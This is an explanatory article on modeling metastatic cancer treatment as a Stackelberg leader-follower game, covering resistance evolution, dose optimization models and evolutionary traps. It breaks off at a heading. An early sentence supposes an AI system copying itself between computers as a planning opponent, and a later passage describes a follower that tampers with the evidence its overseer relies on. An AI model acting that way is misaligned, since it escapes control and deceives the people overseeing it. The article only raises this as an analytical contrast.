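# Cancer treatment as a leader-follower game, and what changes when the opponent can anticipate

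## What does it mean to treat cancer as a leader-follower game?

A leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, is a mathematical model of a contest in which one player commits to an action and the other sees it and responds. Economists developed the model to study competition between firms. Some oncologists and mathematicians now use it to describe treatment of metastatic cancer, which is cancer that has spread to other parts of the body. The physician leads by choosing drugs and doses, and the cancer cells follow by evolving resistance. The physician can work out in advance how the tumor is likely to respond, while the cells can only adapt to treatment they have already encountered. These researchers argue that standard treatment wastes this advantage, and that physicians could control some cancers for longer by using it.

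Unlike tumor cells, a human adversary can plan, and an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer might be able to. The source of the physician's advantage determines how much of it would carry over to a contest with such an opponent.

### Why metastatic cancer becomes resistant

A given drug kills some of the cells in a tumor (the sensitive cells) and spares others (the resistant cells). Cells pass these traits on when they divide, and they compete for limited space and nutrients, so natural selection acts on them. *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* (Wölfl, te Rietmole and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when a doctor gives a high dose. The drug kills the sensitive cells, whose competition was holding the resistant cells back. The resistant cells can then grow faster than they did before treatment, which ecologists call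 competitive release.

Resistant cells are usually there before treatment starts. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, modeled a tumor that grows from a single cell and picks up random mutations. They assumed that about 50 different mutations could each protect a cell against a typical targeted drug (one aimed at a particular molecule the tumor depends on), and that each of these mutations arises about once in a billion cell divisions. With their growth and death rates, their formula gives about 13,000 resistant cells in a lesion of one billion. In the patients whose scans they used to set the model's parameters, lesions shrank under treatment at a median rate of 3% a day. In the model, the resistant cells keep growing at 1% a day during treatment, so the tumor shrinks and then grows back. When Bozic and colleagues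 applied the model to 22 other patients, whose tumors totaled from about one billion to 260 billion cells, it predicted that treatment with a single drug would fail in every patient.

Laboratory work supports this picture for targeted drugs. Oliveira, Milite and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenetic Heritability of Cell Plasticity Drives Cancer Drug Resistance*, tagged cells from a colorectal tumor with DNA barcodes, let them multiply, divided them among wells and treated them with targeted drugs for 45 days. Almost the same barcodes took over in all three wells that received a given drug, so the resistant lineages must have existed before treatment. If resistance had come from new mutations during treatment, different barcodes should have taken over in different wells. Cells also survived the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin, but no lineage expanded at the expense of the rest, which suggests that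 these cells had changed their state without any inherited difference for the drug to select.

Doctors can sometimes find the resistant minority in untreated patients too. The review *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance* (2026) gives the example of T790M, a mutation that protects some lung cancers against the first generation of drugs targeting EGFR, a growth-signaling protein. Very sensitive tests detect the mutation before treatment at frequencies as low as 0.01 to 1%.

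### What the maximum tolerated dose assumes

Doctors usually treat metastatic cancer with the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of a drug, the highest dose a patient can bear. They give it continuously or in identical cycles until the tumor grows again or side effects force them to stop. Researchers find the MTD in early trials by raising the dose step by step until too many patients have unacceptable side effects.

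This practice rests partly on the belief that more drug kills more cancer. The belief made sense for the older chemotherapies, which poison dividing cells, but it is doubtful for many newer drugs. *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* (2025) uses immunotherapy as an example. Some immunotherapies block receptors that restrain immune cells, and once the drug has occupied those receptors, a higher dose adds nothing. Project Optimus, a US Food and Drug Administration program, aims to move drug developers from the highest dose toward the best one. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (2026) traces that change.

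The game theorists dispute a different belief, that killing the most cells does the patient the most good. This belief can be wrong even when a higher dose does kill more cells. Staňková, Brown and colleagues (2018) argue in *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* that maximum killing is the best policy only if no cancer cell can evolve successful resistance to the drug. If some cells are already resistant, or can adapt before the drug kills them, the dose that shrinks the tumor most at first also clears the most room for resistant cells. Even so, Wölfl and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the game-theoretic view, concede that nobody had yet found anything better than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) for some aggressive cancers, such as advanced non-small cell lung cancer.

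### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's payoff, or what it gets, depends on the other players' actions as well as its own. An example with two firms introduces the ideas used in the cancer models.

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and that making it costs nothing. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. If A produces *a* and B produces *b*, B's profit is

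(120 − *a* − *b*) × *b*.

For any given *a*, this is largest when *b* = (120 − *a*)/2. That formula is B's best response, the action that serves B best given what A does. A's best response has the same form, with *a* and *b* swapped.

If the firms choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. The only pair of outputs at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output is 40 each. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600. This pair of outputs is a Nash equilibrium, which means that each player's action is a best response to the other's.

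Now let A go first, by building a factory of a fixed size where B can see it. A knows that B will respond with (120 − *a*)/2, so it substitutes that for *b* in its own profit formula. A's profit becomes (60 − *a*/2) × *a*, which is largest at *a* = 60. B responds with 30 and the price falls to 30. A earns 1,800 and B earns 900. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks its best action given how the follower will respond. The idea comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book, translated as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), described a market in which one firm moves before its rivals.

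A cannot do worse by leading, because it could always produce 40, and B would then produce 40 as well. But A's advantage depends on being unable to back out. Once B has settled on 30, A would prefer to cut its own output to 45 and earn 2,025. If B expected that cut, B would produce more than 30, and A would lose its advantage. Game theorists call binding oneself in this way commitment. A is committed because it cannot easily shrink its factory.

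### The physician as leader

Staňková and colleagues apply this structure to cancer treatment. The physician's action is the treatment, and the payoff is the patient's quality of life, which falls as the tumor grows and as the drug becomes more toxic. The cells' "action" is their level of resistance, and their payoff is survival and proliferation. The physician resembles a predator hunting the cells, but gains no reproductive benefit from killing them and has to respect costs, ethics and the patient's tolerance. The article is a review, best read as an argument about how to think about treatment. It relies mostly on words, illustrated with computer simulations, and does not test a treatment on patients.

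The argument rests on two asymmetries between the physician and the tumor. First, only the physician can anticipate: a doctor who knows some evolutionary biology can consider how the tumor will respond to a drug before prescribing it, whereas cells adapt only to present and past conditions. Second, the physician moves first, because cells do not begin to evolve resistance to a drug until the physician gives it.

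The claim that the physician moves first seems to conflict with evidence that resistant cells exist before treatment. Staňková and colleagues respond that the machinery of resistance may already exist, but selection does not favor it *as* resistance until the drug arrives. The physician does decide when selection starts and in which direction it pushes, but some cells can already resist the drug, and the first dose only determines how much of an advantage that gives them.

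According to the article, standard practice gives up both advantages. Repeating the same drug at the same dose makes treatment predictable, so cells that adapt to today's treatment have also adapted to next month's. In effect, repetition gives the cells the same benefit as foresight, though they cannot anticipate treatment. The doctor then waits for a scan to show growth before switching to whichever drug works best against the tumor in its new state, and the cells adapt to that drug too. From then on, each side responds to the other's last move, and the contest either continues as an arms race or settles at a Nash equilibrium, where changing the treatment alone does not improve the outcome.

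Staňková and colleagues illustrate the point by comparing how a dog and a coyote chase a squirrel. The dog runs straight at the squirrel. When the squirrel heads for the nearest tree, the dog follows in a wide arc, so the squirrel is in effect leading the chase. The coyote has learned where squirrels go, so it runs for the tree and cuts the squirrel off. A doctor who changes drugs only after the tumor has progressed is like the dog, always running toward the opponent's current position.

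The comparison works well for the dog and the coyote but less well for the squirrel, because a tumor, unlike a squirrel, has no destination. When the article describes a tumor as taking over the lead, it means that the doctor has stopped using knowledge of what comes next. The tumor cannot have committed to a plan that the doctor must then accommodate, as firm A did with its factory.

A doctor can also lead while giving the same dose month after month. In later models by some of the same researchers, including those in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) and *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* (Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues, 2024), the leader's best strategy is a constant dose. These models assume a tumor that has settled to a steady size, which is a simpler situation than the one the 2018 article mostly covers. Whether the doctor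 is leading depends on how they chose the dose. Firm A also fixed its output in advance, but it picked 60 by working through B's response. A doctor who prescribes the MTD bases the dose on what the patient can bear, without considering how the tumor will respond. Wölfl and colleagues say that when a protocol fixes the treatment beforehand, the physician is not a real player in the game at all. They apply this even to schedules that pause and restart a drug, if somebody set the switching rules in advance. That seems too strict if those rules came from a model of how the tumor evolves, since choosing a good rule and sticking to it is what a Stackelberg leader does.

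### Followers that inherit their strategies

Firm B finds its best response by observing A's factory and calculating how much to produce. Cancer cells respond through natural selection, which involves no reasoning. Each cell inherits its traits from its parent cell, and traits that suit current conditions become more common because the cells carrying them leave more descendants.

Fishing is a simple example of the same kind of game. In *Fisheries management as a Stackelberg Evolutionary Game*, a manager chooses how heavily to fish, with profit in mind, and the fish population evolves in response. If nets take mostly large fish, fish that mature at a smaller size leave more offspring, and after some generations the stock is made up of smaller fish, even though no fish chose its size.

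Such a process stops at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a trait that no rare mutant can displace once it is common in the population. In the cancer models, each dose of a drug leads to some stable level of resistance, and the curve linking doses to resistance levels corresponds to B's formula in the market. Salvioli and colleagues call this curve a best-response function, but note that it is only "somewhat analogous" to a true one.

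There are at least three reasons for the caution. First, evolution takes time and needs variation to work on, so a tumor may be far from its ESS for most of a patient's treatment, whereas B can jump straight to 30. Second, cells respond only to drugs that are present, whereas a firm may also respond to a rival's threat or a rumor. Third, a tumor is a collection of competing lineages rather than a single player, and selection favors whichever lineage reproduces fastest, whether or not this helps the others. Stein and colleagues make the general point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all the players would do best by cooperating but natural selection favors those who defect.

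### What the physician's advantage consists of

The 2018 article identifies two asymmetries, but its contrast between a rational physician and cells that cannot anticipate combines several differences. The physician's advantage can be separated into four sources, and an opponent could remove some of them without removing the others.

*Moving first* lets one side set the conditions to which the other must respond, but it gives little advantage unless the leader anticipates that response. Suppose firm A builds its factory first but wrongly treats B's output as fixed at 40. A then produces 40, B responds with 40, and A earns the same 1,600 it would have earned without the head start. A doctor who gives the MTD without considering resistance is in much the same position.

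*The physician's foresight* is knowing, at least roughly, how the tumor, as follower, will respond to each treatment the physician might choose. This foresight makes it an advantage to move first, as the leader does. It depends on biology and measurement, and it can be wrong. Doctors often do not know how a tumor resists a given drug, and they see the effects of treatment only through tests that come weeks or months apart.

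*The follower's lack of foresight* makes no difference in the market example. B moves last, so it has no later moves to anticipate and would produce 30 whether or not it could plan. Foresight matters when the leader will move again. Natural selection is a myopic follower, meaning it responds only to present conditions. It will favor a trait that protects cells from today's drug even if that trait makes them vulnerable to the next one. A planning follower, which considers the leader's future moves before it responds, might accept a loss today to avoid that vulnerability.

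The follower's lack of any model of the physician is different from a lack of foresight. A farmer who stores grain for the winter is planning ahead, but does not have to anticipate an opponent. A farmer who hides grain from a tax collector also has to consider what the collector knows, where the collector will look and what the collector will conclude from an empty barn. A follower that could reason this way could predict the leader's moves and tamper with the evidence the leader relies on. Tumors do not do this. For example, physicians track prostate cancer by measuring a protein in the blood, and cancer cells do not release less of that protein in order to change the next prescription.

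## How much does the physician gain by anticipating resistance?

A physician who can foresee how a tumor will evolve should choose better doses than one who cannot. Salvioli and colleagues built a model to quantify the difference. In the model, a physician picks a constant dose of one drug, the tumor evolves a level of resistance in response, and a formula scores the patient's quality of life once the tumor has settled. They compared a physician who gives the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), one who reacts to the resistance that has already evolved, and one who predicts how much resistance each dose will produce.

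A physician who anticipates resistance can never score lower than the other two, because anyone who knows the outcome of every dose can copy a rival's dose if it is the best one. This ranking follows from the definitions, so the useful result is the size of the gap. In Salvioli and colleagues' main published example, a physician who only reacts gets about 95% of the available improvement over the MTD.

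### How the model tumor grows

The model tumor contains sensitive cells, which never change, and resistant cells, whose level of resistance, *u*, can rise or fall over the generations. The dose, *m*, ranges from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the MTD).

A fitness-generating function, or G-function, gives a cell's growth rate from its own trait, the other cells present and the treatment. For a cell of the resistant type whose own resistance is *v*, the function is

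*G* = *r* × e^(−*gv*) × (1 − (0.9 × *S* + *R*)/*K*) − *d* − *m*/(*k* + *bv*),

where *S* and *R* are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells. The letter *v* stands for one cell's resistance and *u* for the usual level among resistant cells. Keeping the two apart makes it possible to ask whether a mutant that differs slightly from the rest would outgrow them.

The first term describes cell division. With no competitors and no resistance, it equals *r* = 0.45 per unit of time. In this model, resistance slows division by the factor e^(−*gv*), with *g* = 0.8. Crowding slows it further, and *K* = 10,000 is the number of cells at which crowding would stop it. The second term, *d* = 0.01, is natural death. The last term is death from the drug, which rises with the dose and falls with resistance. Every cell has some innate protection (*k* = 2), and each unit of resistance adds more (*b* = 10).

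At the MTD, the drug kills nonresistant cells at a rate of 0.5, which is faster than they can divide. If resistance could not evolve, the MTD would cure this patient. But the drug kills cells with a resistance of 0.92 at a rate of only about 0.09. That resistance also lowers their maximum division rate from 0.45 to about 0.21, which is still enough for the tumor to survive.

Sensitive cells follow the same formula with *v* = 0, except that the crowding term is (*S* + 0.15 × *R*)/*K*. A sensitive cell therefore slows the growth of a resistant one almost as much as another resistant cell would, while a resistant cell barely affects a sensitive one. These crowding terms represent the competition that high doses remove. The parameter values do not describe any particular patient. Salvioli and colleagues took most of them from an earlier model, and the ratio between the two competition values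 from research on prostate cancer.

### How resistance settles at a given dose

Natural selection moves *u* in whichever direction raises the cells' growth rate, and it moves faster when the difference in growth is larger. In symbols,

d*u*/d*t* = *σ* × ∂*G*/∂*v*, evaluated at *v* = *u*.

The right-hand side is the slope of the growth rate with respect to a cell's own resistance, multiplied by a constant *σ* that sets the speed of evolution. Changing *σ* affects how long resistance takes to settle, but not the level at which it settles.

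At that level, two conditions hold together. The tumor has stopped growing or shrinking, so *G* = 0. The slope is also zero, which means that a little more resistance would cost a cell as much in slower division as it would save in deaths from the drug. The first condition makes the division term equal to total deaths, *d* + *m*/(*k* + *bv*). Substituting this into the second condition gives

*g* × (*d* + *m*/(*k* + *bv*)) = *bm*/(*k* + *bv*)².

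This is a quadratic equation in *k* + *bv*. With the published parameters, its solution is

*u*\*(*m*) = −0.2 − 5*m* + √(25*m*² + 12.5*m*),

or zero for the tiny doses at which the formula turns negative. The curve *u*\*(*m*) gives the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) for each dose, the tumor's counterpart to firm B's formula in the market example.

Resistance rises steeply with dose and then flattens. It is 0.52 at a dose of 0.1, 0.84 at a dose of 0.5, and 0.92 at the MTD. Halving the dose from the MTD therefore lowers resistance by only about a tenth, so a physician who anticipates the tumor's response can do little to change it with doses that still control the tumor.

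### What counts as a good outcome

Salvioli and colleagues score the patient's quality of life as

*Q* = 1 − *c*₁(*x*/*K*)² − *c*₂*u*² − *c*₃*m*²,

where *x* is the total number of cancer cells. The three penalties are for tumor size, resistance and the drug's toxicity. In the main example the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Because of the squares, each penalty grows faster than the quantity behind it.

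The score *Q* is defined only if the tumor settles at or below 70% of *K*. Above that limit, the disease counts as having progressed. *Q* is also undefined if the tumor disappears, because it is meant for patients whom the drug can stabilize but not cure. It has no clinical unit, so a difference of 0.01 cannot be converted into symptoms or months of life.

A patient feels the tumor and the drug's side effects, but the reason for the third penalty, on resistance itself, is less obvious. Salvioli and colleagues reason that more resistant cells might cause secondary tumors and side effects. In the model, this penalty determines whether the physician gains anything by anticipating resistance.

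### Three ways to choose a dose

With the MTD, the physician sets *m* = 1 whatever the tumor does.

A physician with an *ecologically enlightened strategy* works out how large the tumor would become at each dose if resistance stayed at its current level, then picks the dose with the highest *Q*. Resistance then shifts, the physician revises the dose, and the cycle repeats until dose and resistance stop changing, at a Nash equilibrium.

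A physician with an *evolutionarily enlightened strategy* uses the whole curve *u*\*(*m*). They score every dose at the level of resistance it will eventually produce and choose the dose with the highest score, which gives the Stackelberg equilibrium.

Salvioli and colleagues present their main example in graphs. The values in the following table are new calculations from their published formulas and parameters, with cell numbers as fractions of *K*.

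| | MTD | Ecologically enlightened | Evolutionarily enlightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 0.716 | 0.654 |
| Resistance | 0.924 | 0.885 | 0.874 |
| Sensitive cells | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Resistant cells | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Tumor size | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Penalty for tumor size | 0.145 | 0.222 | 0.245 |
| Penalty for resistance | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Penalty for toxicity | 0.250 | 0.128 | 0.107 |
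| Quality of life, *Q* | 0.391 | 0.453 | 0.457 |

Moving from the MTD to the ecologically enlightened dose raises *Q* by 0.062. Foreseeing evolution raises it by a further 0.004.

A physician who only reacts to resistance also settles on a dose quickly. If the physician starts at the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and waits for resistance to settle at 0.924, the best dose against that level is 0.715. Resistance then falls to 0.885, and the best dose changes only slightly, to 0.716.

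The foreseeing physician cuts the dose further, from 0.716 to 0.654. This reduces the loss from toxicity by 0.021 but increases the loss from tumor size by 0.023, so the cut is worthwhile only because it also lowers resistance, which reduces the loss by another 0.005. The reacting physician treats resistance as fixed and so never counts that benefit.

The extra 0.004 is only what a physician gains by foreseeing resistance instead of waiting for it to appear and responding. It does not include the value of knowing that tumors evolve at all, because the ecologically enlightened physician has already seen the resistance that evolved and adjusted to it. A physician who expected no resistance would predict that the MTD cures the patient, when in the model it leaves a tumor of 0.54*K*.

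### Why the maximum dose loses

The MTD produces the smallest tumor of the three strategies but scores worst, because its toxicity penalty is almost twice that of the next strategy and outweighs the benefit of the smaller tumor. With these parameters, the tumor settles at a smaller size as the dose rises, so a physician who cared only about tumor size would choose the MTD.

This is a weaker criticism of standard practice than game theorists usually make. They argue that physicians lose control of the tumor when high doses remove the sensitive cells that compete with resistant ones. In this example the MTD does remove every sensitive cell, but the drug still restrains the resistant cells enough to keep the tumor below the limit. The objection here is that the extra shrinkage doesn't justify the added harm to the patient, and that judgment depends on the weights in *Q*.

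The earlier version of the model, by Stein and colleagues, seems to support the stronger criticism, because they report that the MTD leads to progression with almost the same parameters. However, their printed formulas also put the tumor at about 0.54*K*, well below their limit of 0.7*K*. In the later paper, Salvioli and colleagues show the MTD stabilizing the tumor.

The model also does not guarantee that the ecologically enlightened strategy beats the MTD. *Game Theory for Managing Evolving Systems* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2023) presents the ranking as a general rule, with the MTD last and the evolutionarily enlightened strategy first. But the definitions guarantee only that the evolutionarily enlightened strategy is at least as good as each of the others. Stein and colleagues more cautiously say that an ecologically enlightened leader "typically" does better than a naive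 one.

### When foresight makes no difference

Stein and colleagues proved a theorem about when the Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide. It compares the conditions that the best dose has to satisfy in each case. At the Nash dose, a small change in dose brings no net benefit if resistance stays fixed:

∂*Q*/∂*m* + (∂*Q*/∂*x*)(∂*x*/∂*m*) = 0.

The first term is the direct effect of the dose, here its toxicity. The second is its effect through tumor size. At the Stackelberg dose, the physician also counts the effect through resistance, so the left-hand side gains the term

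(d*u*\*/d*m*) × (∂*Q*/∂*u* + (∂*Q*/∂*x*)(∂*x*/∂*u*)).

The first factor is how much resistance changes with the dose. The second is how much the patient's score changes with resistance, both directly and through tumor size. If either factor is zero, the two conditions are the same, and so are the strategies. The theorem applies when such conditions identify the best dose, which they may not if that dose lies at a limit of the allowed range.

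Resistance may not respond to the leader at all, in which case the first factor is zero. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with a fishing model in which the trait that best suits the fish to their habitat also makes them easiest to catch. Below a fishing effort of about 0.45, the fish keep that trait, so there is no evolution to foresee. Above that threshold, the population splits into two kinds that are harder to catch but worse suited to the habitat. If the best effort for a manager who only reacts is above the threshold, a manager who foresees the split does better by stopping exactly at it.

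The second factor is zero if resistance affects neither the score directly nor the size of the tumor. Resistance keeps the tumor alive, but the condition on tumor size concerns only small changes around the level where resistance settles. For a given dose, evolution brings resistance to the level at which the tumor is as large as it can be. Near that level, slightly more or less resistance barely changes the tumor's size. Stein and colleagues prove this for a population in which only total numbers matter. The effect of small changes also cancels out in the cancer model, even though its two types of cell compete unequally.

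In the cancer model, therefore, the physician can gain from foresight only through *c*₂, the direct penalty on resistance. When Salvioli and colleagues set *c*₂ to zero, both strategies gave the same dose, which works out at about 0.72. The gain grows with *c*₂. Suppose the penalty on tumor size always has twice the weight of the penalty on toxicity, which keeps the ecologically enlightened dose near 0.716. The gain from foreseeing evolution is zero at *c*₂ = 0, about 0.004 at *c*₂ = 0.25 and about 0.007 at *c*₂ = 0.4.

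The value of foresight thus depends on a penalty that is hard to interpret. The term *c*₂*u*² reflects how resistant the resistant cells are but not how many there are, so a tumor with one highly resistant cell receives the same penalty as a tumor with thousands. A better reason to worry about resistance is that it limits what physicians can do next, but the model has only one drug at one constant dose, so it leaves out later treatments.

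### A dose at the edge of safety

The evolutionarily enlightened dose is 0.654, which leaves the tumor at exactly 0.70*K*, the limit beyond which the disease counts as having progressed. Without that limit, the best dose would be lower, about 0.59, with *Q* at 0.458 and the tumor at 0.73*K*. At a dose of 0.5, the tumor would settle near 0.78*K*.

Salvioli and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in predicting the tumor's response would then let the tumor grow past the limit. They reply that the physician would see the growth, raise the dose a little and stabilize the tumor again, so aiming for the Stackelberg dose is still the best option.

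This works within the model, where a higher dose shrinks the settled tumor and resistance falls again when the dose does. In a clinic, someone must also notice the growth soon enough, and Salvioli and colleagues say that reaching any equilibrium requires frequent measurements of the tumor's size and composition. Adjusting the dose after the tumor grows is also closer to reacting than to anticipating.

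A modest error in estimating the cost of resistance, *g*, can push the tumor above the limit. If the physician believes *g* is 0.8 when it is really 0.7, resistance harms the cells less than expected, and more of it evolves. At the dose of 0.654, the tumor then settles at 0.73*K*, above the limit. At the ecologically enlightened dose of 0.716, it settles at just under 0.70*K*. In this example, optimizing more fully gains the physician 0.004 in *Q* but removes the margin that would have absorbed the error.

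Kleshnina and colleagues similarly suggest that, in models of this kind, the leader may prefer the safer ecologically enlightened strategy when no safe route to the intended equilibrium exists.

### Treating with two drugs

Physicians rarely treat aggressive cancers with a single drug, so Kleshnina and colleagues extended the model to two drugs. The tumor in this model has three cell types. Type 0 cannot evolve resistance, type 1 can evolve resistance to the first drug, and type 2 can evolve resistance to the second. The physician chooses both doses, and *Q* includes a penalty for each dose and for each kind of resistance.

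They compared this with a simpler version in which a single resistant type can evolve resistance to both drugs. The choice matters biologically because protection against one drug may require changes that conflict with protection against the other. In simulations of treatment with one drug, the two versions' predictions clearly differed. Under the Stackelberg treatment with both drugs, the results were similar, and the tumor stayed at a safe size in both versions. Kleshnina and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing the right model may matter less under the Stackelberg strategy. This evidence comes from one set of parameters, so it is only suggestive.

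The original calculation of the best two-drug treatment also had a flaw. Ganzfried, a game theorist, reworked it in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium for Cancer Treatment* (2024) and found that the published model differed slightly from the code released with it. Ganzfried used the code's version. The original code tried doses only in steps of 0.1 and didn't check that the numbers of cells were possible. The best treatment it found was 0.4 of the first drug and 0.5 of the second, with *Q* at 0.599, but the corresponding tumor had −360 cells of type 1.

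Ganzfried wrote the problem as a single optimization, required every cell count to be at least zero and let the doses take any value. The new solution used doses of 0.408 for the first drug and 0.466 for the second, and *Q* was 0.598. Solving the problem this way took less than two seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for the original method. The correction changed the recommended treatment only slightly, but the error shows that a model can produce a plausible dose and score for a tumor with a negative cell count.

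### When one dose can lead to different tumors

Unlike in the examples so far, the same dose can lead to more than one outcome. Satouri, Rezaei and Staňková (2025), in *Stability of the Darwinian Dynamics*, studied the one-drug model with other parameters, including much stronger competition between the two types of cell, chosen to show the model's full range of behavior. In one case, a dose of 0.5 could lead to either a stable tumor of only sensitive cells at 0.42*K* or a stable tumor of only resistant cells at 0.75*K*. By the limit Salvioli and colleagues use, that dose would control the first tumor and fail against the second.

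The tumor's starting condition determined the outcome. The initial level of resistance and number of resistant cells mattered more than the initial number of sensitive cells. From some starting points, resistance grew without limit. That result is hard to interpret biologically, because resistance slows cell division in the formula, so such cells would eventually divide more slowly than they die.

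If a dose can have several outcomes, the leader needs a way to score it. In *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2026) proposes counting only the evolutionarily stable outcomes and stating which of them the leader expects. In the *optimistic* version, the leader assumes that each action will lead to the stable outcome that is best for the leader. In the *pessimistic* version, the leader assumes the worst stable outcome and picks the action whose worst case is least bad. In the case from Satouri and colleagues, an optimistic physician would assume a tumor of 0.42*K* and a pessimistic one would assume 0.75*K*.

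Ganzfried uses a small example to show why the definition has to include stability. Suppose each individual in a population is either type A or type B. When two Bs meet, each gets a payoff of 1, and every other meeting gives both individuals 0. A population of only As is a Nash equilibrium, because a single B among them also gets 0. But once there are a few Bs, they sometimes meet each other and do better than the As, so they spread. A leader who prefers type A therefore can't count on an all-A population lasting just because it is a Nash equilibrium.

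Kleshnina and colleagues doubted that it makes sense to assume the worst of a tumor. In ordinary Stackelberg games, they note, a leader may suppose that a rational follower will choose the most harmful response, but cells do not choose. They suggested that the ecologically enlightened strategy might be less risky when a dose has several possible outcomes, although it would probably mean giving up a better result. Ganzfried answers that a physician can prepare for the worst stable outcome without assuming hostile intent, because they do not know which outcome will occur. The work by Satouri and colleagues suggests that, where possible, it is more informative to measure the tumor's starting state.

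For the two-drug cancer model, Ganzfried computed only the optimistic version. The doses rose slightly compared with an updated calculation of the ordinary Stackelberg solution:

| | Ordinary Stackelberg | Optimistic, evolutionarily stable |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of drug 1 | 0.411 | 0.423 |
| Dose of drug 2 | 0.468 | 0.480 |
| Tumor size (cells) | 6,686 | 6,573 |
| Resistance of type 1 | 0.214 | 0 |
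| Quality of life, *Q* | 0.598 | 0.616 |

About 99% of the rise in *Q*, which looks larger than the whole gain from foreseeing evolution in the one-drug example, comes from a change in how the model treats an absent cell type. In the ordinary solution, there are practically no type 1 cells, yet *Q* still includes a penalty for their resistance. The older formulation requires every type to have a growth rate of exactly zero, even a type the tumor doesn't contain. The new one lets an absent type have a negative growth rate, so type 1 can be completely absent. Its resistance then has no effect on the tumor, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. Ganzfried notes that the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring evolutionary stability.

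The patient's condition is therefore almost the same in both solutions. This result shows the same weakness as in the one-drug model, where the penalty on resistance does not depend on how many cells carry it.

The new definition also does not establish that a treated tumor would ever reach a settled state. In the cancer model, it covers only whether a rare mutant could grow in a tumor that has already done so.

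### What the equations leave out

All these calculations compare constant doses and score only the state in which the tumor finally settles. Kleshnina and colleagues point out that the tumor may take too long to settle, or may progress or even kill the patient on the way. The dose with the best final state may therefore be a poor one during the period before the tumor settles. Comparing only constant doses also leaves out the situation in which foresight should matter most, where the physician changes treatment and can plan the next move before making the current one.

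The equations have no spatial structure either. How strongly two cells compete depends only on their types, and the drug reaches every cell equally. In a real tumor, cells compete mostly with their neighbors, so a sensitive cell at one edge does little to restrain a resistant cell at the opposite edge.

The parameters are uncertain, and some may not be constant. The doctoral thesis *Game theory and cancer* (Garjani, 2025) fitted several growth models to laboratory counts of lung cancer cells, some sensitive to the drug alectinib and others resistant. The cells grew with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells often found in tumors). The strength of competition between the two types varied significantly with these conditions. Fibroblasts allowed both types to persist, while alectinib favored the resistant cells. Salvioli and colleagues keep the competition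 values at 0.9 and 0.15 for every dose. If the drug changes those values, their model will misjudge how large the tumor becomes when the physician changes the dose.

The evolutionarily enlightened physician also needs more information than the other two. Using the MTD requires knowing only what dose the patient can bear. The ecologically enlightened physician needs to know the tumor's present resistance and how its size responds to the drug. The evolutionarily enlightened physician needs to know what resistance would evolve at doses the patient has never received. Kleshnina and colleagues assume that the leader knows this response perfectly, but say this is rarely true. Scans and blood tests can also contain errors. Tests for tumor DNA in the blood may reveal resistant lineages early, but they help less when cells survive by changing their state without a new mutation.

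Patients also differ in how they weigh a larger tumor against a more toxic drug, and the best dose depends on those weights. Kleshnina and colleagues suggest that patients and their doctors should set the weights together. In the one-drug example, the weights affect the dose more than anticipating resistance does. If tumor size and toxicity count equally and resistance has no weight, the best dose is the lowest one that keeps the tumor within the size limit. If only tumor size counts, the best dose is the MTD.

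## How can treatment exploit an opponent that cannot look ahead?

A physician who can switch drugs can exploit a tumor's inability to look ahead by choosing the first drug partly for the weakness it will create in the surviving cells. Under a constant dose, this inability does not put the tumor at a disadvantage.

*Steering Evolution Strategically* (Sandholm, 2015) proposes using computers to find sequences of treatments that exploit evolution's inability to look ahead. Sandholm, a computer scientist who works on algorithms for games such as poker, called this a "wild idea". A physician could steer a disease into a trap, a state that suits the disease for the moment but leaves it vulnerable to the next treatment. Sandholm argues that most doctors give up this advantage by choosing whatever improves the patient's health soonest, when a better sequence might make the patient worse at first.

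### A trap in two moves

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how a trap works. A physician has two drugs, A and B, and gives A first. Cells can survive A by evolving either trait R or trait Q.

| Trait that evolves | Cells' payoff after drug A | Cells' payoff after drug B | Cells' total | Physician's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The physician could instead contain the tumor, holding it at a tolerable size without trying to eliminate it. Containment gives the physician a payoff of 6 whatever the cells do.

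The physician reasons backward from drug B, which eliminates a tumor of R cells but not one of Q cells. The sequence is therefore worth starting only if drug A will produce a tumor of R cells. It will, because R cells do better than Q cells under drug A, by 3 to 2, and drug B has not yet affected either. Drug B then eliminates the tumor, and the physician scores 10. The cells would have scored more in total as Q, but only a follower that could plan would take that into account.

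In practice, the physician cannot be certain which trait will evolve. If R takes over with probability *p*, the sequence is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, which beats containment when *p* is above 1/3. The threshold is higher if a failed trap does more harm. If the physician scored 0 instead of 4 when Q evolved, *p* would have to be above 3/5.

Sandholm discusses how much to rely on such a prediction. The cautious approach is to assume the worst possible response. Here that means assuming Q and choosing containment, which guarantees 6 but makes no use of the cells' myopia. At the other extreme, the physician trusts the prediction completely and sets the trap. One compromise is to exploit the predicted response as fully as possible while ensuring that even the worst response leaves the physician no more than a fixed amount below the guaranteed result. The trap could leave the physician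 2 points worse off than containment, so it is acceptable only to someone willing to risk that much.

### The double bind

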